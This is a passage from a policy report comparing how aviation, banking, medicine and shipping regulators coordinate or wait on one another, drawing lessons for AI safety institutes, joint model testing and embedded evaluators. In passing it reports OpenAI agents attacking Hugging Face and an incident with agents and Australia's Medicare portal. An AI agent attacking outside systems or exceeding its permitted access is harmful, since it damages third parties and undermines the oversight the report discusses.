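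There is good evidence that Australia waited for the European regulator, EASA, rather than the American FAA. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* reports that some agencies were waiting for EASA's decision instead of copying the FAA's. A spokesman for Australia's regulator said of EASA that "their position will be taken into account". Australia then lifted its 737 MAX ban about a month after EASA did. The United States was still legally the State of Design, but some of the FAA's influence had moved to EASA, which other countries now trusted more.

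China set conditions instead of a date. In October 2020, the head of its aviation regulator said that the changes to the aircraft would have to address the findings of both crash investigations (AviTrader, 2020). In March 2021, more than three months after the FAA cleared the aircraft, China still wanted its "major safety concerns" settled before test flights, according to the South China Morning Post. Some analysts suspected that it was using the aircraft as a bargaining chip. Either explanation is possible, and neither involves waiting for the FAA.

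These later delays put few passengers at risk because the aircraft was grounded. They cost airlines money and left passengers with fewer flights to choose from, much as a late approval keeps a drug off the market. The dangerous delay came before March 2019, when the aircraft kept flying while authorities were undecided.

### The fan blades that authorities had already proposed to inspect

The MAX was an emergency that drew worldwide attention. A more ordinary case began on 27 August 2016, when a fan blade broke in an engine of a Southwest Airlines 737-700. The engine was a CFM56-7B, made by a joint venture of American and French companies. On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke in the same type of engine on Southwest flight 1380. Part of the engine's cowling struck the fuselage and dislodged a window, and one passenger died.

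The FAA and EASA had both been working on a fix. In March 2017 the manufacturer introduced an ultrasonic inspection that mechanics could do without removing the engine from the wing. According to Aerossurance's *‘Uncontained’ CFM56-7 FBO Failures*, the FAA proposed making an inspection compulsory on 25 August 2017. That October, Southwest opposed the manufacturer's suggestion that airlines should have less time to comply, saying that the rule would affect 109 of its engines and that it did not track the use of individual blades. EASA published a revised proposal on 8 March 2018 and finalised it later that month.

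The FAA had proposed its rule 235 days before the blade broke but had not yet made it final. Three days after the accident, the agency ordered emergency inspections.

This was slow, but the FAA does not appear to have been waiting for Europe. It had published its own proposal six months before EASA's revised one, and the recorded disagreement was with an American airline over time and cost. Authorities can also act first and invite comments afterwards when they think a danger is urgent, as EASA did when it grounded the MAX.

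A faster rule might have saved the passenger, because an ultrasonic inspection of that engine in 2017 could well have found the crack. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Southwest 1380 Accident*, the crack had probably started before an overhaul in 2012, when the dye test then in use missed it. Slides by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, for *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization* (2019) report that ultrasonic and electrical inspections found 15 more cracked blades elsewhere, for a total of 23.

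But the FAA's proposal probably wouldn't have covered this engine. It applied to engines that had made 15,000 flights since their last visit to a repair shop. Even if the overhaul was on the first day of 2012, the engine would have needed to make more than six flights a day to reach 15,000 before the accident. A busy short-haul aircraft might make five or six on days when it isn't in maintenance. A later shop visit would have reset the count.

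Copying the European order probably wouldn't have helped either, because it came only weeks before the accident and airlines normally get months to complete such inspections. To catch the blade, an authority would have needed a broader rule in 2017 that covered old blades regardless of how recently the engine had been in a shop. Which engines the two authorities chose to inspect mattered much more than which authority acted first.

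### What AI lacks

The United States resembles a State of Design for most frontier AI models but has none of the corresponding duties. In its notice of 11 March 2019, the FAA told foreign authorities what it knew about the Ethiopian crash, what it had done since the Lion Air crash and which 59 operators flew the aircraft. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, no comparable rule required it to explain the danger to foreign safety institutes, and those institutes had no right to join the review of the new safeguard.

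Aviation authorities also know where the aircraft are. The same notice gave a worldwide total of 387, each on some country's register, so each had an authority that could ground it. A centrally served AI model is even easier to control, but nobody keeps a register of copies of an open-weight model, so a regulator issuing a directive about such a model would have no reliable list of people to send it to.

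A duty to notify would not be enough by itself. Canada received the findings of the FAA's alarming risk estimate but did not ask for the underlying analysis. A small AI institute that received a similar warning would need someone able to question it and the authority to act on what they learned.

AI has no common system for reporting and investigating accidents either. Some laws require developers to report incidents to the authority that enforces the law, but not to every country where people use the model. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was built takes part. If AI had the same arrangement, Australia would have led the investigation into the incident involving OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal, with American officials assisting.

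## What happened when banking regulators had already agreed on the rules?

In December 2017 the world's main banking regulators agreed on a set of rules that would start on 1 January 2022. Almost five years after that date, the United States still hasn't adopted them. The Bank of England and the European Commission have postponed parts of the package, and both have publicly cited delays abroad as a reason. No British minister has said anything as clear about the missing AI bill.

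### What the 2017 agreement changed

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set the minimum as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Large banks may calculate many of these weights with their own models, and a bank whose models make its loans look safer needs less capital. The 2017 package, the last part of the Basel III accord, limits this with an output floor. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel III* (2017), a bank's models cannot bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formulas. If the formulas give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. With a 10% requirement, it needs £7.25 billion of capital instead of £6 billion.

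The package also covers operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed computer systems, and market risk, meaning losses on the securities and derivatives that banks trade. Regulators had planned to start the market-risk rules in 2019 but delayed them until 2022 so that they would start with the rest of the package (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, 2017).

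Supervisors from 27 jurisdictions write these standards through the Basel Committee, but the committee cannot impose them, so each member has to put them into its own law. Still, the members had already settled the content, the figures and the date, which makes the package the closest thing in this report to an agreed solution.

### How the start date slipped

In March 2020 the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee gave its members an extra year, until January 2023, because of the pandemic. By the end of September 2022 only eight members had adopted the revised standard formula for credit risk, according to the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness*.

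American regulators published their first proposal in July 2023, almost seven months after the new deadline. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that it would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the affected banking groups. Banks lobbied hard against it. A revision announced in September 2024 cut the increase to 9% for the largest banks. On 19 March 2026, the regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued a new one with no start date, according to EY's *US Basel III Proposal*. The new proposal would lower big Wall Street banks' requirements by about 5%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

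Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave domestic reasons for the new version. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026) she said it would remove overlapping requirements and "right-size calibrations to match actual risk". On 1 December she told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year, as Schroeder reports in *Bowman* (2026).

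The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to introduce Basel 3.1 in January 2025. In September 2023 it moved the date to 1 July 2025, according to Deloitte's *The PRA delays Basel 3.1*. This was also the start date in the American proposal published two months earlier. A year later the PRA delayed the start by another six months, to January 2026, citing other jurisdictions' timetables and feedback from its consultation. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, it moved the start to January 2027. The Bank of England cited "current uncertainty around the timing of implementation" in the United States, as well as competitiveness and growth.

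Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them on 1 January 2027. Banks that want to use their own models for market risk have until January 2028. White and Tabahriti report that the Bank of England said this would give banks more time to prepare, and cited uncertainty about timing in "some other jurisdictions".

The EU applied the agreed Basel III rules on 1 January 2025, except those on market risk. The Commission first postponed the market-risk rules by a year to align with other major jurisdictions and protect European banks from unequal competition, according to EUbusiness' *Basel III market risk prudential requirements postponed*. In 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027, using up the two years of postponement that EU law allowed.

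The wait continued despite this limit, because the same article of the law also lets the Commission amend the rules temporarily. In June 2026, the Commission kept the January 2027 start but added a multiplier that offsets any increase in capital until the end of 2029. The financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said in the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that this gave the EU time "to monitor developments in other major jurisdictions". A Council of the EU document attributes the concern to uncertainties and divergences "particularly in the US".

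EU governments and the European Parliament had at most six months to veto the June measure, and neither appears to have done so. The Commission is also preparing permanent changes. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reports that in early December the Commission was still deciding what they would contain.

### How much of the delay was due to the United States?

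The table measures each delay in months from 1 January 2022 and splits it according to the reasons officials gave. Britain and the EU both chose January 2025 as their start date before American regulators had proposed anything, so the table counts the two years from the pandemic deadline of January 2023 to that date as domestic delay.

| Rules | Start date | Total delay | Pandemic | Domestic timetable and politics | Mixed or unclear reasons | Mainly other countries' delays |
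|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, most rules | January 2027 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| UK, banks' own market-risk models | January 2028 | 72 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| EU, most rules | January 2025 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| EU, market risk on paper | January 2027 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| EU, market risk with its full effect on capital | January 2030 | 96 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 60 |
| US | None set | 59 so far | 12 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

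Waiting for other countries therefore accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the British delay on most rules, and for five of the eight years of delay on the EU's market-risk rules. Most of the American delay came from domestic disputes over how much capital banks should hold, and American officials didn't claim to be waiting for anyone.

The British figure overstates the harm somewhat. The output floor rises in steps, which the PRA shortened so that the full floor would still apply from January 2030. The international timetable, as revised during the pandemic, set January 2028 as the date for the full floor. British banks will therefore start four years after the revised deadline but reach the full floor only two years late.

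Officials may also have cited the United States because it was a more respectable reason than pressure from their own banks. The market-risk rules are unusually complex, which could have justified more time, but complexity explains the EU's latest decision poorly. Under the June measure, banks still have to use the new calculations, with some simplifications, and the multiplier removes their effect on capital. Fear of competition fits that design much better. It also fits the EU's choice of what to postpone, because clients can move derivatives trades to New York far more easily than households can move their mortgages.

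Regulators were also watching countries other than the United States. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reports that the Commission also wanted to see what Britain did. Canada delayed some of its reforms in 2024 over competitive concerns, amid delays in Europe and the United States, according to Investment Executive's *U.K. delays final Basel reforms, again*. Each postponement gave the other regulators another reason to postpone, much as in the models of strategic delay.

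Meanwhile the rule they were waiting for changed. The United States first proposed a large increase in capital requirements, then a small cut, and it has rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about a floor it already applies (Wilkes, *Europe's next chore*, 2026). A regulator that waits for another country to adopt an agreed rule may find that the country no longer supports it.

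### The countries that went ahead

Australia and Canada applied most of the package in 2023, and China and Japan did so in early 2024. According to the Basel Committee (2025), around 80% of its member jurisdictions had the credit-risk rules, the operational-risk rules and the output floor in effect by the end of September 2025. Nearly 40% had the market-risk rules in effect.

These percentages are a poor count of independent decisions because eight of the 27 members are EU countries that apply the same EU law. One decision in Brussels can move the total by 30 percentage points. The 17 members outside the EU, Britain and the United States better show how far other countries felt bound to wait. About ten of them had already applied the market-risk rules.

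No published study appears to have measured whether banks in the countries that went ahead lost trading business to American, British or EU banks. Canada's retreat shows that its regulator was worried, but doesn't prove that Canadian banks lost customers. Switzerland, which applied the whole package in January 2025, would be a natural case to study, but UBS had taken over its main domestic rival, Credit Suisse, in 2023. Any later change in Swiss banks' market share could easily be due to the merger.

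The Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) would help answer only part of the question, because data on banks' capital do not show where their clients went. A proper test would measure how much of each type of trade banks handled before and after their country adopted the rules, and compare the change with that at banks in countries that had postponed them. Nobody seems to have measured the loss that the Commission is trying to prevent by delaying the full effect of its rules until 2030.

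### Does stricter regulation just move the risk?

The argument for waiting is that if only European banks must hold more capital, they will have to charge more, and their clients will take the same trades to American banks. Europe would lose the business without making the world any safer.

Suppose European banks hold 100 identical trades, each backed by €8 million of capital, and a new rule raises this to €10 million, while American banks still need only €8 million. If no trades move to American banks, total capital rises from €800 million to €1 billion. If 30 trades move, it rises to €940 million. The argument is correct that moving business reduces the benefit, but total capital falls back to €800 million only if every trade moves.

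The rule can do harm if the trades move somewhere less safe. If they go to lightly regulated funds that hold only €4 million of capital against each, total capital falls below the original €800 million once more than a third have moved. A regulator that makes this argument should therefore be able to say how much business would leave and where it would go. European officials have mostly spoken of a "level playing field" without publishing an estimate of either.

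Governments care where financial risk is held, even when the total stays the same. If an American bank takes over a dangerous trade and then fails, European taxpayers are less likely to pay for the rescue. They could still suffer in a worldwide financial crisis, as they did in 2008. But a government that wants to protect its public finances has some reason to let the riskiest business move abroad.

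The argument also doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. In the example, the regulators together would get the full €1 billion if they all adopted the rule on the same day, which was the purpose of agreeing in 2017 on a date.

### When the argument applies to AI developers

The comparison with banks works best when a safety rule binds developers according to where they are based. A European bank has to hold capital under EU rules for trades with clients around the world, while its American competitor does not. If the United States required its developers to add a costly safeguard before selling a model anywhere, foreign customers could switch to a Chinese model without it, much like trades moving to the lightly regulated funds. If they chose an open-weight model, which its developer cannot patch after release, the result could be more dangerous than before the rule.

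Most countries considering AI rules are in a different position. The EU's duties for general-purpose models are the same for French and American developers selling to European customers, so they give neither an advantage in that market. European companies that use the models could still be at a disadvantage against foreign companies with access to less restricted ones, but this effect is smaller and less direct. Britain has even less reason to use the argument about competitive disadvantage, because foreign companies build most of the frontier models sold there. Britain's fear of losing investment or product launches is a separate concern.

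The burden a measure places on companies also matters. A bank pays for extra capital for as long as it holds a trade. Some AI safeguards also impose a continuing burden that might drive customers away, like the Fable 5 classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. Reporting a serious incident to a regulator costs a developer little by comparison and doesn't make its model less useful. Few customers would switch to a foreign model to avoid an incident-reporting rule, so a government that delays one cannot reasonably claim to be keeping competition fair.

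### What monitoring and peer review achieved

The Basel Committee has published progress reports for more than a decade, and its *RCAP dashboard* shows which members have adopted each standard. These records make it much easier to see who was late and to check a regulator's claim that everyone else was waiting. At a meeting on 9 March 2026, the Committee's overseers found that about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

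Publicity may have sped up some smaller members, though its effect is hard to separate from other pressures. It plainly did not speed up the United States. It could even make delay easier to justify, since a regulator that wants to postpone can point to members that haven't acted. In 2024 the PRA did cite its monitoring of other countries' timetables, although it would have known about the American delay without a dashboard.

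Peer review goes further than monitoring because it compares the content of each member's rules with the agreed minimum. The Basel Committee publishes a report on each member but cannot fine anyone. The reviews are also slow. The Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* shows that the previous round, which covered banks' long-term funding and their largest exposures, ran from 2018 to 2025. Reviews of the 2017 package began only in 2025. The first reports on the United States and the EU, which cover a separate limit on total borrowing, are due in the second quarter of 2027, more than five years after the package was originally due to take effect. Reviewers cannot assess the American risk-weighting rules until regulators finalise them.

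Reviewers need to check a rule's content because its start date can mislead. The EU's market-risk rules will be in force in January 2027, but the multiplier will cancel the extra capital they were meant to require. An AI regulator could similarly make a safety filter compulsory on the agreed date but set its threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing.

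## Which ways of sharing work spare regulators the wait?

On 17 September 2019, the American, Australian and Canadian medicines regulators approved the same treatment for endometrial cancer (*Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*). They had reviewed it together under Project Orbis, a scheme for cancer drugs that the FDA started that May. In a concurrent review like this one, several authorities assess a product in the same period, share work and decide separately.

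Other countries still approve most Project Orbis drugs months after the United States does. Under a separate WHO scheme, a country relies on the WHO's finished assessment and commits to a decision within 90 days. AI safety institutes also run joint tests, but these don't end in a decision.

### Two ways to review a drug together

To start an Orbis review, a company sends the FDA a short summary of its trial results and its planned filing dates in each country, using the form in the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Project Orbis (PO) Request for Participation*. It then sends each regulator a similar set of documents, called a dossier. The regulators have signed confidentiality agreements, so they can show one another their assessments, which they write on a common FDA template. According to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*,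 the FDA can coordinate questions to the company, but each partner may send its own questions and makes its own decision. The partners are Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

How much the reviews overlap depends on when the company files. In type A, it files with the partner and the FDA at about the same time. In type B, it files with the partner more than 30 days after the FDA. Partners attend the FDA's review meetings in both cases. In type C, the company usually files after the FDA has approved the drug, so the partner gets the FDA's information but has no part in its review. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) describes type C as the most common overall, which means much of Orbis relies on a finished review. Type A is more common than type C in Switzerland,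 where *Project Orbis*, a set of slides by Atiek, shows 35 type A applications and 21 of type C, out of 68 up to June 2024.

The Access Consortium, whose members are Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, has no lead regulator. A company files a nearly identical dossier with each participating country, and the regulators divide the review among themselves. One might assess how the company makes the drug while another assesses the trials in patients. The others check each report, the group sends the company a single list of questions, and each country makes its own decision. Members had approved 60 new drugs this way by the end of 2023. The process was too slow for COVID-19 products, although members exchanged information about them. Companies have to give long notice before they file, and some stay out because the members want different manufacturing data.

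### Most of the time saved comes before the review

Skerritt and his co-authors compare drugs in each scheme with drugs outside it, and report how much sooner companies filed and how much faster regulators decided. The figures are differences between medians, and the Orbis figures compare only cancer drugs.

| Regulator | Access: earlier filing | Access: shorter review | Orbis: earlier filing | Orbis: shorter review |
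|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days | 165 days | 77 days |
| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days | 39 days | 94 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days | 233 days | 120 days |

Except for Orbis in Singapore, most of the gain comes from companies filing earlier. Access regulators received applications 68 to 93 days after the FDA did, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. For most of that year, these regulators were waiting for an application rather than reviewing one slowly, as were the African regulators at the end of the medicine chain.

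*Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic et al., 2024) finds smaller effects. It compares 31 Orbis applications with 41 other cancer applications from 2020 and 2021. The median gap between filing with the FDA and filing in Switzerland was 33 days for Orbis drugs and 168 for the others. The Swiss review took 235.5 days for Orbis drugs and 314 for the others. About 135 of the roughly 210 days saved were therefore saved before the Swiss regulator received the application.

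Both sets of figures probably overstate what the schemes achieve. Companies choose whether to take part, and those ready to file in several countries at once are more likely to join and would have had a short gap anyway. The figures also come from the schemes' supporters. Staff of the Swiss regulator co-wrote the Swiss study, and the affiliations on Skerritt's paper include the drug company Eli Lilly.

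Review times have a different selection problem, because regulators review the most promising drugs faster. Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs*, found that 74 of 81 Orbis drugs had the FDA's priority status. But the Orbis drugs didn't extend patients' lives significantly more than other new cancer drugs, so better drugs may not explain the faster reviews, although only a quarter of the Orbis drugs had survival data at approval. Lau, Mitha and Wills (2026), in *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, report that drugs also miss Orbis for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the timing of trial data or staff shortages.

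Partners still decide later than the FDA. Jenei and her co-authors put the median gap between American and British approval at 172 days, and between American and Canadian approval at 148 days. Partners can lag even when a company files everywhere at about the same time. *Meeting report* describes how the maker of the cancer drug Tukysa applied to five regulators within 30 days. The FDA approved it in four months, and the other four took up to four months more.

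Canada finished a median of 49 days behind the leader in 2020 and 235 days behind in 2023. The delay seems to have grown, though some of the increase may be an artefact, because Orbis only began in May 2019 and a drug with a two-year gap could not have appeared in the 2020 figures.

An earlier approval may also do little for patients if the next step is slow. Among drugs that Canada approved in 2022, Lau and colleagues found that Ontario took an average of 604 days after approval to fund the Orbis drugs and 625 days to fund other priority drugs, a trivial difference in a small sample. An AI institute could have the same problem if it finished a joint test in weeks and its government then had no power to act on the result.

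### Ninety days from the WHO's report

Under the WHO's collaborative registration procedure, a company that already has WHO prequalification asks a country's regulator to use the WHO's work and submits the same dossier that the WHO approved. If the regulator agrees, it receives the WHO's assessment reports and inspection findings and commits to a decision within 90 days. It then has 30 more days to tell the company and the WHO what it decided. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains that the regulator does not have to inspect the factory or repeat the full assessment, but still makes its own decision.

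National registration in Africa typically took one to two years, so a 90-day decision would cut most of that time. By 2018 the procedure covered 36 countries and a group of 15 Caribbean nations, and had produced 403 registrations since 2013, according to *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*. That count doesn't show how many decisions met the deadline or how long the same products would have taken otherwise. They may have taken less time than usual anyway, because companies presumably enter products with complete files in countries where they want to sell.

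The promise to decide within 90 days of the WHO's report also does not shorten the wait for that report. India authorised the COVID-19 vaccine Corbevax, and other countries wanted it. *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic* (Mahoney, Hotez and Bottazzi, 2023) reports that the WHO had still not prequalified it more than a year later, which probably kept those countries from buying it. Mahoney, Hotez and Bottazzi work at the centre that developed the vaccine, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

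Followers also need the full report. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* summarises a survey of 21 African regulators in which limited access to the original assessments was one of the main barriers to reliance. Richer countries have the same problem. Skerritt and colleagues say regulators rely mainly on the EMA, partly because they struggle to get unredacted reports from the FDA.

Britain goes further and will recognise some foreign drug approvals within 60 days, but it excludes the first drug of a new class and drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere. Regulators are evidently least willing to rely on others when a product is new and there is little evidence about it, as with most frontier AI models at release.

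### What the AI institutes do together

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (DSIT, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

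The network has published three joint testing exercises, the first in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the aim was to develop a better, shared way to run such tests. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises don't include the United States.

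These exercises produce methods rather than verdicts on models. A regulator that joins an Orbis review must eventually approve or refuse a drug application. The AI network has no application to decide and no deadline, and most of its members could not block a model anyway. No government appears to have cited any of the three exercises as a reason for a decision about a model.

AI came closest to a concurrent review in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Each institute has since worked mainly under its own agreements with developers. Edwards reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Its newer agreements allow tests in classified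 settings, which foreign testers would find hard to join.

The British institute and the American centre still have a memorandum on sharing research and model tests, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments. The developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. In September the White House asked developers to let American testers go first, and the British did not receive Mythos 5.1. Testing in sequence had replaced joint testing, and the tester with fewer publicly reported findings now went first.

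### What an institute needs before it can use another's results

One institute can rely on another's work only if both are assessing the same product. The WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests applies only if the manufacturer keeps the same version, factory, components and instructions, according to *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*. AI models change much faster than diagnostic tests. The British institute tested two versions of Mythos a month apart, and the newer one succeeded twice as often in the simulated network attack. A foreign body that relied on the first report would have badly underestimated the newer version.

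A usable test report would have to state more than the model's name: which safeguards were on, which tools the model had and how many attempts the testers allowed. Developers often give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, so the centre's results could look much worse than those of an institute that tested the public version of the same model.

Security is a second obstacle, and it delayed the EU's cybersecurity agency when Anthropic first offered Mythos. A small institute could avoid some of this problem by sending its test questions to an institute that already has access to the model and getting back the answers. The American centre is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might make this easier. The small institute would still depend on the larger one's cooperation.

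AI tests are also harder to interpret than drug trials. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said that it is very difficult to make test results meaningful outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that results vary more when testers move from a single model to several interacting agents. Two institutes could therefore get different results from the same model without either making a mistake. The network's work on common methods leads to no decisions, but it is useful because an institute can't rely on a foreign result it wouldn't know how to reproduce.

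Someone at the receiving institute must also be able to question the report. Otherwise, relying on it under a 90-day deadline becomes automatic approval. This matters more if the lead institute's independence is in doubt. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the American centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could alter or mute the centre's findings. A foreign institute could guard against this by asking for the test records as well as the conclusions.

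### Do shared tests produce shared mistakes?

The lung cancer drug mobocertinib seems to show the danger of sharing work. The FDA approved it based on an early trial in which 28% of patients responded, and Britain approved it through Orbis. A later trial found no benefit. The American approval ended in October 2023 and the British one in March 2024.

But Orbis may not be to blame. British reviewers would have seen the same early trial if they had worked alone, and could easily have reached the same conclusion. The Swiss record suggests that reviewers who work together can still disagree. Switzerland and the FDA reached different decisions on 5 of 26 Orbis applications (19%) and on 10 of 41 others (24%). One more disagreement on an Orbis application would have nearly closed the gap, so these numbers give little reason to think that Orbis led Swiss reviewers to copy the FDA.

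The Access Consortium takes a bigger risk, since one regulator may do the only full assessment of part of a dossier. Whether that is wise depends on how much work there is. Suppose an AI model might be dangerous in any of 20 ways and is dangerous in one. Two institutes have time to test for ten each, and a test for the right danger detects it 80% of the time. If they divide the list, they find the danger 80% of the time. If both test for the same ten, there is a 50% chance that the danger is among them and then a 96% chance that at least one institute detects it, or 48% overall.

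Dividing the work is therefore much better while some dangers remain untested. Once the institutes have covered the list, repeating tests becomes more useful, but only if the second institute uses a different method. If both run the same faulty test, the second result makes the first look more reliable than it is. The sensible compromise is to divide most of the list and repeat only the few tests where a miss would be worst, with neither institute seeing the other's results first.

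### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving these evaluators much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee has. They could then examine sources of risk that outside tests miss, such as how a company monitors the agents it uses internally. An evaluator with this access might have noticed the OpenAI agents before they attacked Hugging Face. GovAI wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating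 serious problems.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has decided who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Placing evaluators inside a company is much less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

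Foreign governments would learn something from public reports, but possibly too late. If an evaluator found a danger just after one quarterly report, it could stay unpublished for three months, and the leading model typically changes nearly twice in that time. Every government would also be reading the same evaluator's work, with the same blind spots. The companies might remove the details a foreign institute most needed, for sound security reasons or commercial ones.

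Governments would learn of a serious finding sooner if a contract obliged the evaluator to notify several of them on the same day. GovAI lists disclosure and escalation among the questions to be settled in each arrangement, so the companies could still agree to this. The US government might object, because it has already asked developers to put its own testers first. Without such a contract, the EU's AI Office could still try to obtain an evaluator's report by using its power to demand documents from the developer, but Britain's institute would have to ask for it.

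## Which rules bring an agreed fix into force without waiting for one leader?

After a joint review, each country still has to put the fix into force, which adds a final delay. International shipping avoids most of this delay because a new safety standard takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object, so a government that does nothing accepts it. An aviation authority that automatically adopts foreign airworthiness directives also skips a second decision, but unlike shipping, it depends on a single leader, the State of Design.

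### How silence became consent at sea

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum safety standards for merchant ships. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments in six years between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

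Under the old rule, a country could delay an amendment just by not replying. Suppose 100 countries belong to a convention, 60 accept an amendment and 40 never reply. The amendment fails because it needs 67 acceptances. If silence counts as acceptance, it passes because no country has objected.

The 1974 version of SOLAS made that change, which IMO calls tacit acceptance. Governments still have to adopt the amendment first, which at a conference takes two-thirds of those present and voting, according to the treaty text on i-law, a legal database. IMO then sends it to every member country. Most technical amendments count as accepted two years later, although IMO's safety committee can set a different period of at least a year. An amendment fails at this stage only if more than a third of the countries object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A country that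 objects to a successful amendment can stay outside it, but other countries may then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that point.

According to IMO's own comparison, amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, whereas none took effect under the old rule. The comparison may slightly overstate the new procedure's benefit, because governments have more reason to weaken an amendment before adoption if they know it will bind them by default. But since no amendments took effect before, weaker texts can hardly explain most of the improvement.

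The faster procedure also took years to take effect, because governments had to accept the 1974 convention one by one, and it entered into force only in May 1980. The convention included the stalled amendments, so the oldest of them took about 14 years to become binding.

### Where a determined country can still block

IMO lists eight steps from submitting an amendment to enforcing it, and tacit acceptance shortens only one. Opponents can still stop an amendment before adoption, as they did with the Net-Zero Framework, which would amend MARPOL to set up a carbon-pricing system for ships. MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships, also uses tacit acceptance.

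Countries approved the IMO Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025. Before the meeting to adopt it that October, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported it, as gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year* reports. On the meeting's last day, 57 countries voted to adjourn for a year and 49 to continue, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

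Opponents also challenged the procedure. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, describes a proposal at the October meeting to require explicit acceptance, so that each country that did not answer would have counted against the framework. gCaptain's sources attribute the proposal to the United States and Saudi Arabia. Many countries supported it, including some that had long doubted that a pollution convention was the right place for an economic measure.

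On 30 November 2026, Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that any adoption of the framework would have to wait until 2027. Days later, governments approved a compromise text that weakens the measures they had agreed on, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

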